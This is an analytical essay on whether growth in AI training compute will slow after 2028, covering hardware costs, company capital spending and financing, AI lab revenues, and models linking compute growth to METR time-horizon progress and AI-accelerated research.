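In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculated how much growth would slow if spending stopped rising. He compared the computing systems used for the largest pretraining runs and extended the trend.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100s | 7.2e18 | |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | 1e20 | $4 billion to $5 billion |
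| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1e21 | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | projection | 1.5e22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | projection | about 1.9e23 | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, speed rose about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year, while the cost of a system rose 2.35x a year. That cost growth is lower than Epoch AI's 3.5x because Epoch AI measures the cost of a training run, and runs have also been getting longer. Dividing 3.5 by the 1.4x yearly growth in duration gives 2.5x, close to Nesov's 2.35x.

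In 2025, Nesov thought a $140 billion system was borderline plausible, but that nobody would build a $770 billion one by 2030 unless AI had become much more capable. If spending on a system stopped rising in 2028, its speed would grow only as fast as price-performance, which he put at 1.4x a year. Speed would have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that increase would take

years = ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 7.6 ÷ 0.336 ≈ 22.6

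so an increase that took six years the first time would last until about 2050 the second time. Nesov could be wrong about the maximum without changing this much. If a developer did build the $770 billion system, the slowdown would start two years later and growth would then fall to the same 1.4x a year.

### Cheaper chips and more factories

Readers of Nesov's post thought he had overstated the slowdown. One pointed out that Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make. If competition removed most of that margin, data centres with Nvidia chips would cost 30% to 60% less. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would take only 2.8 years off the 22.6, because the margin can be removed only once. He later put Nvidia's margin at about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, so removing it would save less than a year. If the margin disappeared before 2028, growth would be even faster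 during the fast period, which would increase the contrast with the decades that follow.

Another commenter calculated growth from chip supply instead of budgets. For the next three years, he expected chips to improve 1.35x a year, AI chip production to grow 1.65x and the share of chips used in the largest training run to grow 1.5x. Together these give 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's 3.55x. Once the share stopped growing, he expected production to grow 1.3x a year and chips to improve 1.2x, which gives 1.56x. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years and end in 2045.

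Nesov reached the same date with a different argument, a comparison with the dot-com boom. The largest building projects of that boom, by telecom companies such as Global Crossing, cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI spending grew about as slowly after a bust, at 1.1x a year, compute would grow 1.54x a year. But he expected growth to be uneven, with many AI companies failing in the early 2030s and spending then growing faster from a lower level.

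The latest trend in price-performance is also somewhat better than the one Nesov used.

| Assumption after 2028 | Growth per year | Years for another 2,000-fold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat spending, Nesov's price trend | 1.4x | 23 |
| Flat spending, latest price trend | 1.49x | 19 |
| Flat spending, low end of the latest estimate | 1.36x | 25 |
| Flat spending, high end of the latest estimate | 1.66x | 15 |
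| Growing production and better chips | 1.56x | 17 |
| Spending up 10% a year, latest price trend | 1.64x | 15 |

Each of these is at least two and a half times as long as the original six years, so the replies change the date by several years but still leave a large slowdown if spending does level off.

The 1.49x rate may be too high for a forecast that runs to the 2040s. Epoch AI measured it over only three years, when buyers were moving to a new generation of chips and Google and Amazon were buying more of their own designs. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e provided 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google doesn't pay a designer's profit margin on its own chip. Switching completely to such chips would give a one-time gain equal to about 2.3 years of the trend.

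Price-performance might also depend on spending. A commenter argued that chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if sales stopped growing, research budgets would stop growing too, and hardware might almost stop improving. Nesov agreed that this would deepen the slowdown, but noted that the price trend had continued for decades even as the technologies behind it changed. Nobody has tested this with a long plateau in AI spending, which is a reason to give the lower rates in the table more weight.

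### Larger investments take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that growth in spending could slow well before companies reach the limit of what they can afford. As a developer invests more in compute, it has to wait for things that take longer to build.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 | Google Cloud requires at most three days' notice for a reservation |
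| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years | Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years | xAI built Colossus in 122 days, far faster than usual |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years | A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, planned to take two years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | The main equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive |
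| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years | TSMC's Arizona factory takes about three years, plus permits |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the lead time, which grows by four to five years as investment rises from $30 million to $300 billion. This slows the growth of spending if investors wait to see what one round earns before they pay for the next.

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that the amount was growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but allowing for lead times moved the date to around 2035. The delay reaches five years, even though investment rises by less than two orders of magnitude, because each round starts late and takes longer than the one before. If the first 2.2-fold increase takes one year and each later one takes four months longer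 than the one before, five increases take about eight years instead of five, or ten years if the first is also four months slower. Five increases would bring OpenAI to about $770 billion.

Because the delays accumulate, the result depends heavily on how fast lead times grow. Edelman and Ho thought it plausible that a tenfold increase would add only four months to the lead time. Using that figure in the same calculation moves the trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2032. They also noted that developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and that a government could pay for a crash programme.

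Some lead times have already turned out shorter than they expected. In 2025, they cited late 2029 or 2030 as the completion date for Meta's Hyperion. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have its 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

### What the largest companies spend

Five companies expect up to $828 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This covers data centres, chips and other equipment, though not all of it is for AI.

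| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, including xAI | up to $88 billion |

Amazon alone is spending more in a year than the $140 billion that Nesov's 2028 system would cost. Buildings, cooling and power would add about $60 billion, but a company could spread the total over two years, so money looks like a weaker obstacle to the 2028 system than it did in 2025. The sites are further behind, with Hyperion's planned capacity for January 2028 only a quarter of what Nesov projected for that year. A developer would have to combine several sites or wait. The $770 billion system for 2030 would still cost nearly as much as the five companies together are spending in 2026.

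Spending has grown much faster than the cash that pays for it. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their cash from operations had grown 23% a year. On those trends, the five companies' total capital spending would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI projected that Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in 2028.

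Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Microsoft was the exception. Alphabet reached this point two quarters earlier than the trend implied and Meta four quarters earlier, though a single quarter can be unusual. These companies can now raise spending faster than their cash flow only by using up savings, borrowing or selling shares.

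Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed to spending more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) divides this into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's is over $800 billion, nearly half of it for data centre leases that haven't started yet and run for up to 30 years.

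These commitments make a sudden stop less likely, but they don't mean that spending will keep growing. The $1.9 trillion of purchases would cover a little over two years of spending at the 2026 rate, and some of it is for other things, such as Meta's consumer devices and Amazon's video content. The cost of the leases is spread over years, so the annual amount is much smaller than the total.

### Who would lend the money

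Outside investors have so far made up the difference. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that much smaller companies can borrow too. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly all of the $50 billion.

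A company set up for the purpose borrows about $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google supporting the rent.

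This is good evidence that a shortage of finance won't stop growth in the next year or two. It also counts against the assumption that investors wait for results, since they agreed to much of this lending before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. But most of the lenders relied on guarantees from Broadcom or Google, and Google's parent now has negative free cash flow and over $1 trillion of commitments of its own. The same few companies can't guarantee ever larger debts indefinitely.

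Lenders are also exposed to the same two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the major cloud companies have yet to fulfil, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. If either company's revenue fell short of expectations, several of the largest spenders would lose expected income at once.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

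In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

These figures don't fit the slowdown that Edelman and Ho predicted. If lead times had begun to hold OpenAI back, its growth should have fallen below 2.2x a year, but it rose to 3x. Both developers mostly rent their compute, so they could use data centres that other companies had started years earlier and outbid other customers for existing ones. Neither source of growth will last once the two companies use most of the world's chips. Further increases will then have to come from new buildings and factories, so lead times may still matter.

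OpenAI's plans already depend on very large new investments. Epoch AI reports that the company forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts by 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, so ten more gigawatts would cost about $380 billion, most of which OpenAI's suppliers and their lenders would pay.

### Spending as a share of world output

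The table starts from AI investment of 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion a year, roughly the 2026 level. It shows how long spending would take to reach larger shares if the world economy grows 2% a year. The second column gives the growth in computing power bought each year, which is the growth in spending multiplied by 1.49.

| Growth in spending per year | Growth in computing power bought | Years to 2% of world output | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
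| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2x | 1.8x | 4.3 | 9.9 | 14 |
| 1.7x | 2.5x | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 2.7x | 4x | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The middle row is roughly the recent trend. Spending growth of 1.7x a year multiplied by 1.49 gives 2.5x, which matches the measured growth in the computing power of chips sold. If this trend continued, spending on AI data centres would reach a tenth of world output by early 2031. The bottom row shows the spending growth needed for the total supply of computing power to grow as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's has. At that rate, spending would reach a tenth of world output before the end of 2028.

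Analysts' forecasts for 2027 lie between the top two rows of the table, but their past forecasts have been too low. Evercore and Bank of America forecast $1 trillion of AI-related capital spending in 2027, about 20% more than the five companies' 2026 total. The average Wall Street forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026).

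A single training system would take a smaller share of world output, about 0.7% for the $770 billion system. That is possible if total spending keeps growing. At 1.7x a year, total spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, and the system would take about a tenth of one year's spending. If total spending stayed at $1 trillion, the system would take about three-quarters of it. Whether Nesov's slowdown begins in 2028 or a few years later therefore depends mostly on total spending, which depends on what AI earns.

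### What revenue would have to do

OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grown another 3.5x in the first eight months of 2026. The whole generative AI industry was earning nearly $200 billion a year.

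Based on what today's technology giants earn, Nesov suggested in 2025 that the winning AI companies could plausibly reach revenue of $100 billion a year if AI didn't get much better. OpenAI and Anthropic have together passed that level, and Anthropic alone reached $65 billion. Nesov thought much higher revenue would require AI to take over part of the work that people do, for which the world pays tens of trillions of dollars a year.

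Revenue doesn't yet cover the investment. In the long run, a company that spends a fixed amount on equipment every year has to earn at least that much beyond its other costs, however long the equipment lasts. While spending is growing, profits look better because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If equipment lasts five years and spending grows 1.7x a year, the cost deducted from profit each year is only about 45% of that year's spending. This helps explain how Alphabet and Meta can be very profitable while running out of free cash. If spending stopped growing, the deduction would rise to equal spending within five years, so companies would need much more revenue even to hold spending steady.

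For spending to keep growing 1.7x a year without relying more and more on outside money, AI revenue has to grow considerably faster than that. Starting from $200 billion of revenue and $1 trillion of spending, the outcomes are very different:

- If revenue triples every year, it catches up with spending in about 2.8 years, when both are around $4.5 trillion, or 4% of world output.
- If revenue grows 2.5x a year, it catches up in about four years, at $9 trillion.
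- If revenue doubles every year, spending exceeds the output of the whole world before revenue catches up.

This overstates the problem somewhat, because companies also use some of the chips to earn money in other ways, such as choosing advertisements on Instagram, but understates it in that developers also have to pay for staff and other costs. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, by the consultancy Bain, estimated that the data centres would require $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030. Revenue would have to grow only 1.8x a year from 2026 to reach that. But Bain made its estimate when Alphabet planned to spend up to $93 billion a year, less than half of its 2026 budget, so the requirement is probably higher now.

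The two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, differ in how much of their compute spending their revenue covers. Anthropic earned over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*) and reportedly spent about $6 billion on compute. OpenAI budgeted $50 billion for compute in 2026, but its revenue in August was running at just over $40 billion a year. Anthropic made its first profit in the quarter when its revenue first passed OpenAI's, while OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*).

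Revenue growth may already be slowing in 2026. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and took about four months to double again, though You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take this literally. They calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, so growth must slow before then or transform the economy. If revenue tripled once more, to over $300 billion by August 2027, they think AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stopped improving then. An industry of that size would have to spend nearly all its revenue to keep buying equipment at the 2026 rate.

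## What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

AI models would keep improving if spending on compute levelled off, because chips would still get cheaper and researchers would still find better algorithms. How much progress slowed would depend on how researchers find those algorithms. If they do it mainly by thinking and writing code, algorithms could keep improving at the same pace. If they need large experiments on many chips, slower compute growth would also slow improvements in algorithms, and AI progress would slow much more.

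### A model of ability and compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how slower compute growth would affect AI progress if better algorithms depend on experiments. They measured ability by time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and measures task length by how long skilled people take. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

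In the model, time horizon depends on effective compute. The gain from better algorithms, A, grows through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The main result follows in four steps, with all growth rates in logarithmic terms:

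1. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β. A therefore grows λ/β times as fast as E.
2. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, effective compute grows 1 + λ/β times as fast as research compute.
3. From 2019 to 2025, research compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates. This implies that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthened the time horizon by the same percentage.
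4. The growth rate of time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of research compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that with unchanged algorithms, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long (an exponent of 0.454). They also cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency relative to that of research compute. Together, these estimates imply that the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as research compute (0.454 × (1 + 0.95)). Compute growth of 4x a year would then lengthen the time horizon 3.4x a year, close to the 3.3x that METR measured, or a doubling every seven months.

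The table applies the rule to slower rates, assuming that compute growth of 4x a year goes with a doubling every seven months. World chip sales have recently grown about 2.5x a year. Cheaper chips and ordinary economic growth would provide roughly 1.5x a year.

| Growth in research compute per year | Doubling time of time horizon | Time for a tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4x | 7 months | 1.9 years |
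| 2.5x | 11 months | 2.9 years |
| 2x | 14 months | 3.9 years |
| 1.5x | 24 months | 6.6 years |

### Evidence from two model families

The third step is the easiest to check. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are families of open models, each trained at several sizes with the same methods within each family. If the theoretical model is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

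Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. After they allowed for different starting levels on each benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models did somewhat worse than predicted. Meta had trained every Llama model on the same text, so larger models had less text per parameter. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

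The fit is good, but it supports only the claim about training compute. The test deliberately kept algorithms the same, so it doesn't show whether better algorithms come from experiments. Whitfill and colleagues also estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

### How long the delays would be

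Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which imply that compute will keep growing at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. A model that can do one-month tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

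The delay is longer at an 80% success rate because models reach a given task length later at that rate, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth slows. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

The delays could be longer if extra compute becomes less useful as models improve. A curve that flattens fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than a straight line does, with an R-squared of 0.972. Under that curve, the delay in reaching 50% success on one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. Because this result depends on a slight bend in data from only two model families, it is more a reason to treat the main forecast as uncertain than a separate forecast.

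### Whether research needs chips or researchers

The forecast depends most on the assumption that compute alone limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it keeps the equations simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out a rapid take-off driven by AI systems that do research.

Including human researchers in the model changes the result little. If research output depends on both labour and compute, halving compute growth lowers the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, but AI could make the supply of research labour grow much faster.

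In that version of the model, labour has a weight of 0.67 and compute has the rest. If a developer's compute stopped growing, its research labour would have to grow about 8x a year for algorithms to keep improving 3.7x a year, the rate the model gives when compute grows 4x. Better algorithms would supply part of this labour growth, because the same chips could run more copies of an AI researcher. If efficiency in running models also improved 3.7x a year, each copy would have to become about 2.1 times as productive every year to make up the rest, which is demanding but not absurd given recent progress.

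More labour may not always make up for less compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made the first empirical estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies. In its baseline version, compute and labour replace each other easily, but in a version where experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the elasticity is close to zero.

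The main question is therefore how large an experiment has to be. Researchers can try many ideas on small models, but some methods work only at large scale. If a useful experiment needs a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, a developer can't run more of them by hiring a million AI researchers. Figures on research compute and wages are too scarce to settle the question.

Theoretical work on automated AI research can also leave out the computing power needed for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models when copies of the best AI, running on a fixed stock of chips, can replace human researchers. It leaves experiments for future research. A developer with a fixed number of chips would have to divide them between running AI researchers and testing their ideas.

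### Whether AI can do more with the same chips

Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some people who follow the use of AI in AI research expect it to lead to full automation and dramatically faster progress, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software researchers already use. By late 2026 there was evidence for both views, but none came from a developer whose compute had stopped growing.

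Models are still weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task was to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

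In another test, METR compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and found that they were better value than people only for budgets of up to $3,000, and in some cases not at all. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while the later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks its setup wasted some of that money, but cheap AI labour may still leave compute as the main expense, even when each experiment takes under two minutes.

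### The speed-up at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up at the time of the study.

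The result is less certain than the interval suggests. Other ways of doing the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But some forecasts had been too low. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year.

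METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That leaves the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, since otherwise they can't test their extra ideas. Tadepalli used a formula of Greenblatt's:

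software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the work researchers can do and the company doubles their compute to match, progress becomes twice as fast, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% reduces the share due to AI to 44%. Tadepalli inferred the increase in compute from the company's incentives, so the exact split is uncertain. If compute reached a ceiling and stayed fixed, the formula implies that doubling labour would make progress only 1.46 times as fast, and that doubling the speed of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour.

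METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. But Anthropic's compute was growing about 4x a year at the time, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing. Measures of output can also be misleading. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

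### What Google reports

Google's leaders also credit AI with speeding up their research. In October 2026, co-founder Sergey Brin said that development was accelerating and that models had begun to help build their successors, as 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026) reports. According to Google's safety report on one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, AI agents served as assistants that greatly raised efficiency. They wrote most of the production code and fixed bugs, but people still had to review code changes before submission. In an interview published at the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called such assistance a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

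These statements are weaker evidence than METR's study of Anthropic, because both executives had a product to promote and heavy use of AI doesn't by itself show that progress is faster. AI could do a large share of the research while progress stays on trend, if new ideas are getting harder to find.

### What the faster growth since 2024 implies

Time horizons have recently grown faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues used. METR (2026) remeasured the models with more long tasks and still found a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for the whole period since 2019. But the plot that METR replaced in November 2026 showed a doubling every four months towards the end of the period, according to Newsroom America. That is growth of 8x a year, compared with 3.3x for a seven-month doubling.

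Some of this may come from how METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could make growth look unusually fast while models pass through the lower range, but GPT-5 was past that range by August 2025.

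The longest time horizons are also unreliable. When METR updated its tests in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and later that year it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could make the time horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3.

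If the faster growth is real, time horizon hasn't stayed proportional to compute. Its logarithm has grown 1.75 times as fast as before, while training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020 with no similar speedup. Developers must have found ways to get more ability from each FLOP.

Much of the extra growth probably came from reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by moving compute from pretraining, without buying more chips. It can do this only once, and the returns from reinforcement learning can level off before it has made the full shift. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models work without outside tools, and suggests this is because developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on that kind of work.

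Even if time horizons doubled every four months instead of every seven for only two years, models would end up about 18 months ahead of the old trend. If the faster rate lasted longer, some milestones would arrive before compute growth slowed. A time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, is 6.2 doublings beyond GPT-5's. If each doubling took seven months, models would reach it in March 2029, which agrees with the trend in the forecast. If each took four months, they would reach it in September 2027, before a slowdown in 2028 could delay it.

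A slowdown would still delay AI's ability to do longer tasks. In the model, if research compute grew only 1.5x a year, AI would take another seven years to get from tasks that take a working month to tasks that take a working year.

### Whether better algorithms run out

There must be some minimum amount of compute needed to train a model of a given ability, but nobody knows what it is. The NanoGPT speedrun shows little sign of a limit. By some measures, contributors have made training 700 times as efficient as it was for GPT-2, a gain of about 2.5x a year. Each successful contribution since January 2025 has produced roughly the same percentage improvement and seems to have taken about the same human effort. However, the speedrun covers only one small model with a fixed target, and the estimates of effort come partly from interviews with two contributors and partly from an AI model's guesses.

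The more immediate concern is that some algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributed 88% of its measured gain of 2.1x a year to changes whose benefit depends on scale. If that part shrank in proportion to compute growth, slowing compute growth from 5x a year to 1.5x would cut the total algorithmic gain to about 1.3x a year. Effective compute would then grow about 1.9x a year instead of 10.5x. Researchers would get less benefit from ideas that work best on larger models, even if they hadn't run out of ideas.

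This is a separate reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow along with compute, and it would apply even if experiments were free. AI researchers could avoid this slowdown only by finding improvements that work at a fixed scale. The size of the effect is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5x a year from their own framework, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x.

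### How soon a slowdown would show

Greenblatt has also argued that AI progress would lag a compute slowdown by years. Whitfill and colleagues mostly ignore such delays, because in their model algorithms adjust to a change in compute growth within months. But this adjustment time is inversely proportional to the growth rate of compute, so algorithms would take longer to adjust if a ceiling slowed that growth.

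Suppose the growth in experimental compute suddenly drops from 4x a year to 1.5x, and doubling the compute for experiments doubles the speed of research at any given level of technology (λ = 1). With λ/β at 0.95, the model gives these rates:

| Time since compute growth slowed | Algorithmic progress per year |
| --- | --- |
| Just before | 3.7x |
| 1 year | 2.1x |
| 2 years | 1.75x |
| 5 years | 1.5x |

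When compute growth slows, algorithms at first keep improving faster than their eventual rate because the developer still has many chips relative to the ideas it has already found. This delay leaves algorithms about 3.2 times better than if their progress had slowed at once, a gain that would take three years at the slower rate.

Other delays would add to this one. The stock of chips would keep growing for years after spending levelled off, and each new model takes months to train and release. Good models released in the first year or two after compute growth slowed would therefore be poor evidence that compute no longer mattered.

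## How to judge which investments are worth making

Developers have to choose their investments years before they can tell whether compute growth has slowed. A gigawatt data centre that a company orders in December 2026 will open around the end of 2028, just when Nesov thought spending on the largest training systems might level off. Five questions help in comparing such investments:

1. How many orders of magnitude can it still add? Lengthening a run from three and a half months to nine adds 0.4.
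2. Does the gain end with one run or carry over to every later one?
3. Would waiting make it cheaper, or make it obsolete?
4. Does it relieve the constraint that binds now? More chips are useless to a developer without the electricity to run them.
5. Does it pay off before growth slows?

### Three ways to double effective compute

Consider a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, lasting three and a half months. At 40% utilisation it needs about 650 million H100-hours, which cost $1.3 billion at $2 each. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a range of $1.50 to $3 an hour, which gives $1 billion to $2 billion. The developer could double the run's effective compute in three ways:

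- **Train for twice as long.** This costs another $1.3 billion and delays the model by three and a half months.
- **Use twice as many chips.** Renting them also costs $1.3 billion, with no delay if somebody has them to rent. Buying 250,000 H100-equivalents and housing them costs about $7.2 billion, at $38 billion a gigawatt and Colossus 2's energy efficiency.
- **Find methods that halve the compute needed.** Suppose the research costs $4 billion.

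The research figure is a rough guess. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute about $500 million of it to final training runs. If the other $4.5 billion paid for a year of algorithmic progress at 2.7x, which halves the compute needed for a given result 1.4 times, each halving cost about $3.1 billion. The same calculation for 2025 gives $5.7 billion. The true cost could be well above or below these estimates, because OpenAI also learned from other companies' discoveries and spent some of the compute on other things.

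| Runs that benefit | Twice as long | Twice the chips, rented | Twice the chips, bought | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $7.2 billion | $4 billion |
| 3 | $3.9 billion | $3.9 billion | $7.2 billion | $4 billion |
| 4 | $5.2 billion | $5.2 billion | $7.2 billion | $4 billion |
| 6 | $7.8 billion | $7.8 billion | $7.2 billion | $4 billion |
| 12 | $15.6 billion | $15.6 billion | $7.2 billion | $4 billion |

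For a single run, renting is the best choice. Research becomes cheaper than renting at the fourth run, and buying becomes cheaper than renting at the sixth. (The table ignores the cost of running bought chips and the money they could earn between runs.)

Research is an even better investment if training runs keep growing. If the developer trains a new model every six months and spends 3.5x more each year, research pays for itself by the third run, because it doubles the effective compute of every run. The 250,000 purchased chips, by contrast, add a fixed amount of compute. After two years of growth at 5x a year, a run would be 25 times as large as the first, and the chips would add only 4% to it.

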